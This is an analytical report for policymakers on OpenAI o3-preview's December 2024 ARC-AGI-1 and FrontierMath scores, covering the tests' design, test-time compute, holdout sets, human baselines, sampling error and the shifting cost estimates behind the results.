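# OpenAI o3's ARC-AGI and FrontierMath Scores as Evidence for Policymakers

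## The December 2024 announcement and the two tests

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented test scores for o3, an AI model that the public could not yet use. The presentation was the last of the "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of broadcasts that had opened with the launch of o1, the company's first reasoning model (a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers). Safety researchers could apply for early access to o3 until 10 January, according to the automatic transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to release the full model after the end of January.

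The name o3 refers to two models. The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was not the model in its December 2024 broadcast. OpenAI confirmed this for an update to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs one of the two tests discussed here. ARC Prize later called the December model o3-preview, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the successor to ARC Prize's test, also calls it a "preview version".

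Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, began with o3-preview's results on mathematics and science tests. The model scored 96.7% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, where o1 had scored 83.3%, and 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, where o1 had scored 78%. Chen conceded that these tests were close to saturation, the point at which the best models all do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. He and a guest from ARC Prize then turned to two tests on which earlier models had done badly.

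| Test | o3-preview | Best earlier score on the presenters' charts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, low-compute run | 75.7% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-1, high-compute run | 87.5% | 32% |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | 2.0% |

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded the ARC-AGI values in *Live blog* as they appeared on screen, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* includes the FrontierMath chart. The 32% is o1's score at its highest setting. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a higher score on the same puzzles, 43%, for an entry by Ryan Greenblatt, and 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without additions. The jump is large compared with any of these scores, but largest compared with those of OpenAI's own earlier models.

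### ARC-AGI-1: finding a rule from a few examples

Both tests are benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) defines as standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks that should represent real-world usage. ARC-AGI-1 fits the real-world requirement poorly, since recolouring small grids is not a job people do. Its designer chose the puzzles for what success on them would reveal about the solver.

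Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, a little over three on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then receives a new input and has to build the output from scratch, including its height and width. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example on two-by-two grids. In the first pair, the top left cell of the input has colour 1 and the other three are blank, while all four cells of the output have colour 1. The second pair follows the same pattern with colour 4 at the bottom left, and the third with colour 6. The test input has one cell of colour 8, at the bottom right. Neither that colour nor that position occurs in the examples, so copying an earlier output won't work. A solver that has worked out the rule (fill the grid with the one colour present) answers with four cells of colour 8.

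Full-sized puzzles use up to ten colours on grids of up to thirty cells a side. geometor's *004 • History* prints one input-output pair from such a puzzle. The input is a nine-by-nine grid with two coloured cells. In the output, the cell of colour 2 gains a cell of colour 4 at each corner, and the cell of colour 1 gains a cell of colour 7 directly above, below and on either side. The solver has to notice that the rule depends on the colour.

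One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out the original rules, which gave a solver three tries at each test grid and defined the score as the share of puzzles solved outright. ARC Prize's count in 2024 must have differed in some detail, because 75.7% of 100 puzzles is not a whole number.

François Chollet based the test on a distinction between skill, which is how well a system performs a task, and intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and practice. Developers can make a system highly skilled by training it on nearly everything a test contains. Chollet tried to prevent this by making every puzzle different and keeping some of them secret. He also limited the knowledge a solver needs to things close to innate in people, such as recognizing that objects hold together,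 counting and comparing them, and elementary geometry. He wrote that a typical person can solve most of the puzzles without practice. If the design works, a model with a high score has worked out something new during the test.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet said the makers of an ideal benchmark should establish its validity by measuring how closely success on it correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks. Officials need that measurement to infer anything about jobs or cyberattacks from a puzzle score. Chollet also defined efficiency in terms of prior knowledge and practice and left computing power as an optional refinement, so his definition does not penalize a model for solving a puzzle at enormous expense. ARC Prize first announced that every reported score would have to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside the o3-preview results.

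On the day of the broadcast, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's post that passing ARC-AGI-1 does not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. Readers could infer otherwise from the test's name and from ARC Prize's own description of it as an "AGI yardstick". Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes one puzzle that o3 failed, in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue every rectangle that a line crosses. There is still dispute over what a correct grid proves, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 have acquired each rule as a skill they can reuse on closely related problems.

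### FrontierMath: hard problems with checkable answers

The research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, six weeks before the broadcast. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the test as hundreds of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write and that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Leading models already scored above 90% on the older mathematics tests. Epoch AI wanted to test whether AI systems could manage the long chains of exact reasoning that research requires, and mathematics suited this because a computer can check the answers.

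One published sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 (the highest power of the unknown is 19) with a prescribed structure of irreducible components, the pieces into which algebraic geometers break up a curve or surface. Another is to find a prime number at which a certain sequence of integers has a special kind of continuity.

Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and no proof is required. The model can write and run code while it works, and in the set-up that Epoch AI describes, it submits a short Python function that returns the answer. A script compares this with the known solution. The problem writers chose large numbers or complicated objects as answers so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and reviewers looked for shortcuts. However, the script checks only the final answer, so a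 model that reaches the right integer through a heuristic earns the same mark as one that derives it soundly.

When Epoch AI tested six leading models in 2024, none solved more than 2% of the problems. o3-preview scored 25.2%, but that score gives little indication of which problems it solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now sorts them by difficulty, and the three lower tiers alone range from undergraduate exercises to problems for an advanced graduate student. The answer key has also proved less reliable than it first seemed. In 2024, second reviews of a sample found errors in about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct.

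### Test-time compute

Both scores also depended on how much computing power the model used on each problem. This is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computing power used to train the model. Increasing test-time compute to get better answers is called inference scaling. Developers can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or have it attempt the same problem many times and then select one answer, such as the most frequent.

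Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of solving a problem. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is one in a thousand, 6 attempts give a chance of about 0.6%, and 1,024 attempts give about 64%. The 64% is an upper limit on the chance that the system submits the right answer, because it still has to pick that answer out from a thousand wrong ones, and a majority vote would fail to do so.

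ARC Prize used those two values of *k* when it tested o3-preview, with 6 attempts per puzzle in the low-compute run and 1,024 in the high-compute run. (Its table labels the runs by efficiency, so the low-compute run is "high" and the high-compute run is "low".) The high-compute run made about 170 times as many attempts, and the score rose by 11.8 percentage points. On 100 puzzles, the low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and the high-compute run used 5.7 billion. Both totals come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The average attempt was therefore about the same length in both runs, although Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described the high-compute run on stage as asking o3 to think longer.

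Chollet did not know how the system chose among its attempts, but he speculated that some kind of evaluator model guided the search. The public had less information about the FrontierMath result. Chen said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive" test-time settings, but he did not say how many attempts were made.

### Public, semi-private and holdout problems

A test score means less if the developer had the questions beforehand. ARC-AGI-1 has a public evaluation set of 400 puzzles that anyone can download and train on. Icecuber, a program that won an earlier ARC competition, solved 39% of the public puzzles but only 17% of a set that was not on the internet. The public puzzles are somewhat easier, which explains part of the gap, but the gap still shows how much a public score can overstate a system's ability.

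Both ARC-AGI-1 scores in the table come from the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The set is only semi-private because ARC Prize must send the puzzles to a company's servers to test that company's model. ARC Prize's current policy requires companies to agree not to retain any of the data, but it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. For its prize competition, ARC Prize uses a separate, fully private set that very few people can access.

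FrontierMath's problems are unpublished apart from some samples, but OpenAI paid for the set and had access to most of it. A holdout set, made up of problems whose solutions the developer never receives, lets someone else test the developer's model independently. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published that explanation, after the broadcast, so no independent holdout test supported the 25.2% score when OpenAI announced it.

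### From the broadcast to governments

The scores reached officials in four steps. OpenAI announced them first, and ARC Prize published its own post later the same morning with attempt counts, token counts and examples of failure. Experts then included the scores in a synthesis for governments, and ministers signed a foreword to it.

Kamradt told viewers that human performance on ARC-AGI-1 was comparable to a threshold of 85%, which o3-preview had passed. Willison, typing as he listened, misrecorded this as the much stronger claim that a model had beaten the top human result for the first time. Altman and Chen did not claim to have built AGI, but the Fortune headline that day for Goldman (2024), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, included the question "Is this AGI?"

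The *International AI Safety Report* was a synthesis by 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Writing ended on 5 December, before OpenAI announced o3, so Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the project, added a note on o3 at the front. The report appeared in January 2025, within six weeks of that announcement and ahead of an international AI summit in Paris. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who had co-written the FrontierMath announcement, was also in the report's writing group. In their foreword, the French and British ministers responsible for AI, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, wrote that the capabilities of advanced AI had continued to grow, but they did not mention o3.

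What an official could rightly conclude from the two scores depended on the date, because the relevant facts came out in pieces. The number of attempts per ARC-AGI puzzle was public on the first day. Epoch AI explained OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems only later, and buyers of o3 didn't learn until April 2025 that they were getting a different model from the one tested.

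## The ARC-AGI result: a test run by the benchmark's owner

ARC Prize gave o3-preview the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and marked the answers itself. This makes the result easier to trust than a score a company measures on its own product, although OpenAI chose the two compute levels and ran the model on its own servers. ARC Prize tested the model at both levels on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. At low compute, with 6 attempts per puzzle, o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set and 82.8% on the public set. At high compute, with 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and 91.5%. A semi-private puzzle took an average of 1.3 minutes at low compute and 13.8 minutes at high compute.

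The scores on the 100 puzzles are not whole numbers because some puzzles have more than one test grid. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained this in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), a post she wrote the day after the broadcast. ARC Prize allows two guesses at each grid, so the system had to reduce its 6 or 1,024 attempts to at most two answers. Mitchell understood that it submitted its most common answer, but OpenAI had revealed little about how the model worked.

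ARC Prize used two sets of puzzles to check for overfitting, which here means doing better on puzzles that developers could study than on ones they could not. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on that year's contest, treats a gap of more than ten points between the two sets as a sign of overfitting. o3-preview's gap was 7.1 points in the low-compute run and 4.0 in the high-compute run. The gap for an entry by Ekin Akyürek and his team was 15.3 points.

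This check would not reveal a leak of the semi-private puzzles, which OpenAI's servers had already received when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. But a leak should have raised o3-preview's score on the semi-private puzzles relative to its score on the public ones, and the model scored lower on the semi-private puzzles at both compute levels.

### Earlier scores on the same test

How big the jump looks depends heavily on which earlier result it is set against.

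| System | Score | Puzzle set | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private | One attempt from a plain prompt |
| o1-preview | 18% | Semi-private | One attempt from a plain prompt |
| o1 | 32% | Semi-private | Highest reasoning setting |
| Ryan Greenblatt's entry | 43% | Semi-private | GPT-4o writes thousands of programs per puzzle |
| Jeremy Berman's entry | 53.6% | Semi-private | Mix of written programs and directly predicted grids |
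| The ARChitects (contest winners) | 53.5% | Private | Small model that trains further on each puzzle during the test |
| Pooled contest entries | 81% | Private | Many low-compute programs together |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 75.7% | Semi-private | 6 attempts |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | 87.5% | Semi-private | 1,024 attempts |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 82.8% | Public | 6 attempts |
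| o3-preview, high-compute run | 91.5% | Public | 1,024 attempts |

The gap between GPT-4o's 5% and o3-preview's 87.5% reflects differences in how the models were used as well as in the models themselves. Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score to 43% by changing only the method. His program had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. The fairest comparison with the state of the field in December 2024 is Berman's 53.6%, which o3-preview beat by 22 points in its low-compute run. Its 44-point lead over o1 is a better measure of how far OpenAI's own models had come in a few months, but the number of attempts may have differed there too.

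The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, pointed out that OpenAI's chart and the one in ARC Prize's post both left out many results, including Akyürek's 47.5% on the semi-private set. He thought the omissions made the advance over the rest of the field look far bigger than it was. The complaint is fair, but o3-preview would still have been first by a wide margin if the charts had included every omitted result.

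The 81% scored by a collection of cheap contest programs is harder to interpret. ARC Prize mentioned it as a sign that the test was approaching saturation, and it is higher than the score from o3-preview's low-compute run. However, the programs ran on the private set, and Chollet and colleagues warn that the sets may differ in difficulty for people, which makes scores on them hard to compare. Over the years, the contests had also reported around 10,000 scores on the private puzzles back to entrants, and each score revealed a little about their contents.

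ARC Prize did not explain how it pooled the entries either. To get a similar earlier figure, 49% for the 2020 contest, Chollet and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if at least one team had solved it. If ARC Prize calculated the 81% the same way, that figure overstates what a working system could do, because such a system has to choose which program's answer to submit. The 81% is still good evidence that cheap, specialised programs could solve most puzzles of this type by late 2024.

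### Sampling error

A set of 100 puzzles is small, and a different 100 of the same type would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* puzzles extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either side. For a score of 75.7% on 100 puzzles, the margin is 8.4 percentage points, which gives a range of 67% to 84%. For the high-compute run, the margin is 6.5 points and the range is 81% to 94%.

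This uncertainty is far too small to explain the jump. The same formula gives o1 a range of 23% to 41% and Berman's entry a range of 44% to 63%, both entirely below the range for o3-preview's weaker run. The formula is also cautious for comparing systems, because they all faced the same 100 puzzles and a lucky draw of easy ones would have helped every system, not just o3-preview.

Mitchell wrote that 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions, and this is true of more precise claims. Kamradt said o3-preview had passed a human-level threshold of 85%, but 85% is well inside the range for the high-compute run. The gain from extra compute is also uncertain on the semi-private set. It was 11.8 points with a margin of 10.6, if the two runs are treated as independent, so it could have been close to zero. On the public set, which is four times as large, the gain was 8.7 points with a margin of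 4.6, so more attempts almost certainly did help.

All these margins account only for chance in which puzzles were selected. They would be just as narrow if the model had had an unfair advantage on every puzzle.

### How people score

The 85% threshold appears to come from an early estimate of average human performance. Mitchell put that estimate at about 85% and noted that it came from part of the training set, which is easier than the evaluation sets. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, give the earlier figure as 83.8%, measured on 40 training puzzles. In their own, much larger study, 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, tried all 800 public puzzles between them. Most participants received five puzzles after one practice puzzle, and about ten people tried each evaluation puzzle.

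On the public evaluation set, people solved an average of 47.8% of puzzles on the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. On the training set, people solved 76.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants on the evaluation set left before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

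ARC Prize also ran o3-preview on the public evaluation set and allows two guesses, so the closest human comparison for the model's scores of 82.8% and 91.5% is 60.2%. The model did much better than the average participant, but the participants saw coloured pictures, while o3-preview received rows of digits, and they learned after each attempt whether it was right. They were paid $10, plus a dollar if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as how a paid internet worker will typically perform at that rate, not as a universal estimate of human ability.

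Capable people who take the test seriously do far better. According to Chollet and colleagues, two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. In the larger study, about ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. o3-preview failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts at each. Officials could take the claim that the model had reached human level as true of the average online worker, but it had not matched the best human solvers.

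### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize disclosed this in its same-day post and said it did not know how much of the score was due to this training, because it had not yet tested a version without it. ARC Prize's later post, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), gives the share as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Taken literally, that would be 750 of 1,000 puzzles, including hundreds from the evaluation sets. The later wording is probably imprecise, since the earlier wording is more specific and Mitchell also gives the figure as 300 of 400.

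The training matters because ARC-AGI-1 is meant to measure how well a solver copes with something new. Mitchell considered it a good test partly because a solver should need little or no practice on such puzzles, and all the leading entries of 2024 had disappointed her in this respect. Marcus argued that viewers of the broadcast would have thought the model took the test without practice, as a person would, and that Altman added to the confusion by saying OpenAI had not targeted the test. Marcus also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that systems close to AGI would no longer need training on a particular task.

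The training set is meant to be trained on. Chollet and colleagues describe its 400 puzzles as a way to demonstrate the format and let a system learn the basic concepts that the test assumes. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't pass the evaluation by memorising the rules of the training puzzles. Contest entrants had trained on much more than OpenAI said it had. One public collection offers 400,000 extra puzzles in the same style, and a leading team, MindsAI, also trained its model on the public evaluation set. Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its rules but objected to the impression that OpenAI gave.

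Both sides have a point, because they are addressing different questions. The training does not invalidate o3-preview's place on the leaderboard, since its rivals had trained too, but it weakens any comparison with people, who had one practice puzzle, and with GPT-4o, which ARC Prize tested with a plain prompt. It also leaves open how the model would have done on a new type of puzzle with no training set, which is closer to what an official would want to know.

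Running the same model without the ARC-AGI training would have shown how much that training contributed. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that this would have been the best test. OpenAI did not directly train the released o3 on ARC-AGI, but the April 2025 tests of that version could not isolate the training's effect, because the model also had less test-time compute and differed in other ways.

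### Chollet's interpretation

Chollet called o3-preview's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He was an unlikely person to praise a language model, because he and his colleagues at ARC Prize had written in their contest report that progress towards AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024, while companies trained ever larger models.

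Chollet reasoned that a language model absorbs millions of small programs from human writing, by which he meant reusable ways of turning one piece of text into another. When prompted, the model retrieves one of these programs and applies it. With enough training data, this can produce any level of skill at a familiar task, but it fails when no stored program fits. He took the ARC-AGI-1 scores as evidence, since four years of growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4o had raised them only from 0% to 5%. He believed that a system must also combine pieces it already has into a new program to handle a new task, and that OpenAI's reasoning models had begun to do this.

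He guessed that o3-preview did so by searching through many possible chains of thought (step-by-step descriptions of how to solve the puzzle), with an evaluator model judging which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores a branching tree of possible moves. On this account, each chain of thought is itself a program written in ordinary language.

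Chollet also saw limits in such a system. Nobody can run a chain of thought and check the result, as with computer code, so the evaluator has to judge it and may make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. He believed the system depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. He did not consider o3 to be AGI, and he expected it to struggle with the next version of the test.

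Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Mitchell quotes, thought the talk of tree search was misguided and that o1 and o3 could simply be one language model writing out its answer. Mitchell did not know which of them was right, and the token counts do not settle it. On the semi-private set, an average attempt was about the same length in both runs. On the public set, it was about 23,000 tokens in the high-compute run and 46,000 in the other. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones. This is consistent with simple repeated sampling, but it does not show what happened within an attempt.

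Chollet wrote that o3's improvement proved that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result. If Lambert was right, o3-preview had much the same architecture as its predecessors, and the improvement came from how OpenAI trained it. Chollet's more basic claim does not depend on what caused the improvement. o3-preview solved most of a set of puzzles whose rules it had to work out, and earlier language models given a plain prompt had failed nearly all of them.

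### Objections to that interpretation

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing power, not to intelligence. Both work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted earlier ARC competitions. They argue that every ARC-AGI-1 rule combines a few operations from a small, known set, such as recolouring cells or mirroring a grid, and that a solver can test any candidate rule on the example pairs before submitting an answer. A system can therefore succeed by trying many combinations. In most real situations, nobody supplies the set of operations, and a wrong attempt has consequences, as it does for a driver taking a bend.

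The contest record partly supports Pfister and Jud. The 2020 entries together reached 49% with programs that did little more than try combinations by brute force, and Chollet and colleagues accept that a large part of the test therefore carries no useful signal about AGI. But the argument has gaps as an account of o3-preview. Pfister and Jud treat Chollet's conjecture about search as established fact. The model also scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, which is hardly a bulk trial unless it tried many rules within each attempt of about 56,000 tokens.

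Another estimate from the contest report counts against them. Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, but o3-preview exceeded 85% with 1,024 attempts. Although each attempt was much longer than a short program, the model must have been far better at choosing what to try.

Pfister and Jud make a stronger argument about what the score predicts. Success on puzzles where a solver can check its rule in advance is weak evidence that it will succeed where it can't. They acknowledge that mathematics allows this kind of checking, but it isn't possible in much of the work that governments hope or fear AI will do.

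In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, explained the size of the jump differently. He sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 struggled with puzzles of more than about 512 cells, while o3-preview coped with up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle that size will solve many more of them, even if its reasoning has improved only a little. By contrast, LeGris and colleagues found practically no relation between the size of the output grid and human success on the evaluation set.

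To test the idea, Bober-Irizar took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved at the first attempt, and doubled every row and column. Each puzzle's rule stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. The experiment shows that grid size held back a weaker model. Bober-Irizar had no access to o3-preview, so he could not test how much of its gain came from handling large grids better. If his explanation is right, earlier models' scores understated their reasoning ability, and the change in December 2024 was less sudden than it looked.

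Mitchell's main question was whether o3 solved the puzzles with ideas that would carry over to other situations. She and her colleagues later tested this on the released o3 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each about one concept such as "inside and outside". They asked the model for the rule as well as the answer grid, then judged whether the rule was the one the designers intended, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

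With puzzles in text form, o3 at its medium setting produced the correct grid 77.1% of the time, compared with 73% for people. When it could also run Python code, it scored 75.6%, but about 27% of those correct answers were paired with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Some of the models' rules relied on the digits that represent colours in the text version, such as removing the shape whose colour has the lowest number. Such a rule can fit every example by chance but would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

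The human figure is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. They also did not test o3-preview. Their main study left out the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which may allow fewer shortcuts, but their preliminary experiments on those puzzles also suggested overfitting to the digits that stand for colours. Still, o3 gave the intended rule with most of its correct answers. The study is a reason to discount the score somewhat as a measure of abstract reasoning, but not to conclude that the model merely exploited quirks of the format.

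One correct grid is weak evidence that a solver has understood a rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the grids right. It would have got all ten right on about 63% of the puzzles if it either had each rule or lacked it, and on about 1% if its successes were scattered at random. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, which suggests that these models often have a rule that works on some grids and fails on others. Nobody has published a test of this kind on o3-preview, and ARC-AGI-1 could not have revealed the problem because most of its puzzles have only one test grid.

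## What the ARC-AGI runs cost

The widely quoted costs of the o3-preview runs, from $20 to more than $30,000 per puzzle, are estimates. o3 had no price in December 2024, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the list price of another OpenAI model. ARC Prize has since changed the assumed price twice, but the token counts for the semi-private puzzles remain 33.5 million at low compute and 5.7 billion at high compute.

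OpenAI charges developers more for each token a model writes than for each token they send to it. ARC Prize's cost estimates match what the runs would cost if every token were charged at the higher price.

| Date of estimate | Price taken from | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $2,010 ($20 per puzzle) | $342,000 ($3,420 per puzzle) |
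| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $20,100 ($201 per puzzle) | $3,420,000 ($34,200 per puzzle) |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $2,680 ($27 per puzzle) | $456,000 ($4,560 per puzzle) |

### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize's original table put the cost of the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to about $60 per million. OpenAI's product page *o1* lists the same price for that model's output. The original table listed the high-compute run as using about 172 times as much compute, but gave no cost because OpenAI had not settled its prices. Chollet wrote that a single puzzle could cost thousands of dollars.

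Readers could multiply $20 by 172 to get about $3,400 per puzzle, a figure that Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* later attributed to ARC Prize. Willison used the same method for the public set and got $1.15 million. His estimate was about twice too high, because the high-compute run on that set used only 86 times as many tokens as the low-compute run. At $60 per million tokens, the high-compute run would have cost $570,000.

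On 19 March 2025, OpenAI began selling o1-pro to developers at ten times the price of o1 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI platform*). *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) gave the output prices as $600 per million tokens for o1-pro and $60 for o1. ARC Prize adopted the o1-pro price on 24 March, which raised its cost estimates tenfold.

*OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 3 April that the estimate for the high-compute run had risen from about $3,000 to nearly $30,000 per puzzle, and described o3's results as revised and less impressive. But the scores had not changed. ARC Prize had only replaced one guess about the price with another, without measuring anything new about the model's use of compute. Sherwood News noted that OpenAI had still not released its computing costs, and the company did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

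In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* gave another set of costs for the two runs, $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The $200 figure matches the o1-pro price, but the $20,000 figure doesn't. The high-compute run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would cost $34,200 at o1-pro's $600 per million.

On 10 December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI's *Pricing* lists at $80 per million output tokens. The estimates fell to $27 and $4,560 per puzzle, not far above where they had started. (ARC Prize's table rounds the first figure down to $26.)

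ARC Prize's table still lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, apparently an oversight. That is ten times the original $6,677 and implies a price of about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the run would have cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle. The table therefore makes the public puzzles look six times as expensive to solve as the semi-private ones, although they took slightly fewer tokens each.

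### The $10,000 limit

The choice of price also affects whether o3-preview complied with the leaderboard's rules. According to Chollet and colleagues, entries on the public leaderboard could use up to $10,000 in API credits, which developers buy in advance to use a company's models. ARC Prize announced that the low-compute run was within this limit and qualified for first place. The run was well within the limit at the o1 price, but at the o1-pro price the semi-private puzzles alone would have cost $20,100, just over twice the limit.

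ARC Prize applied its cost limit inconsistently after its March revision. Sherwood News quoted a leaderboard notice saying that the chart showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The notice said the high-compute run was missing but did not mention the low-compute run, which was also over the limit at the price ARC Prize had just adopted. At the o3-pro price, the low-compute run falls under the limit if only the semi-private puzzles count, but costs $11,560 if the public puzzles count too. The high-compute run cost at least 34 times the limit at every price.

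The assumed price also affects a more important comparison, between the cost of o3-preview and that of Greenblatt's approach. Chollet and colleagues argued that a score now describes a method together with its compute budget. They estimated that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% on 100 puzzles for several million dollars. o3-preview's high-compute run beat 85% for $342,000 at the o1 price, which is a large saving, but for $3.4 million at the o1-pro price, which may be no saving.

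### List price and actual cost

ARC Prize's testing policy specifies retail prices rather than a company's own costs. This makes sense for comparing products on sale, because buyers can see what each result would cost them, but it works less well for a model that nobody could buy.

List prices can also change while the model stays the same. Willison (2025) reported in June that OpenAI had cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, "for the very same model". An OpenAI employee credited engineering improvements, so some of the cut probably reflected lower costs. At $8 per million tokens, the December 2024 runs would have cost $2.68 and $456 per puzzle. The released o3 is a different model from the one used in those runs, so these figures are not better estimates, but they show how much the estimated cost depends on the price used.

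The March 2025 figures may be too high because they use o1-pro's price per token. OpenAI's product page for o1-pro describes the model as a version of o1 that uses more compute to think harder, so its higher price may cover extra work that customers never see as tokens. ARC Prize's token count for o3-preview already seems to include all 6 or 1,024 attempts. If so, applying the o1-pro price to those tokens would count much of the extra work twice.

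OpenAI published neither the cost of the FrontierMath run nor a token count from which to estimate it. Officials therefore had no data for comparing the cost of a solved mathematics problem with a specialist's fee.

### Was the ability too expensive to matter?

ARC Prize said it had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Compared with that, the low-compute run cost 4 times as much per puzzle at the o1 price, 40 times as much at the o1-pro price and about 5 times as much at the o3-pro price. The high-compute run cost about 700 to 7,000 times as much.

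In *OpenAI's Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query*, Landymore called the expense of running o3 its one big drawback. On this view, a model that needs thousands of dollars to solve a grid puzzle is only a demonstration, and governments need not plan around it yet. Chollet agreed that o3 was not yet economical, but he expected the cost to fall quickly over the next few months and years. He told readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". If he was right, the fact that o3 had the ability mattered more in December 2024 than what it cost to run.

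Even at the time, the case for dismissing the result was weaker than the headlines suggested, because the cost figures in the thousands of dollars applied only to the high-compute run. Most of the jump in score came from the low-compute run, in which o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, far above any earlier entry, for what was then estimated at $20 per puzzle. At the current estimate, the low-compute run cost about $35 for each puzzle solved, while each additional puzzle solved in the high-compute run cost about $38,000.

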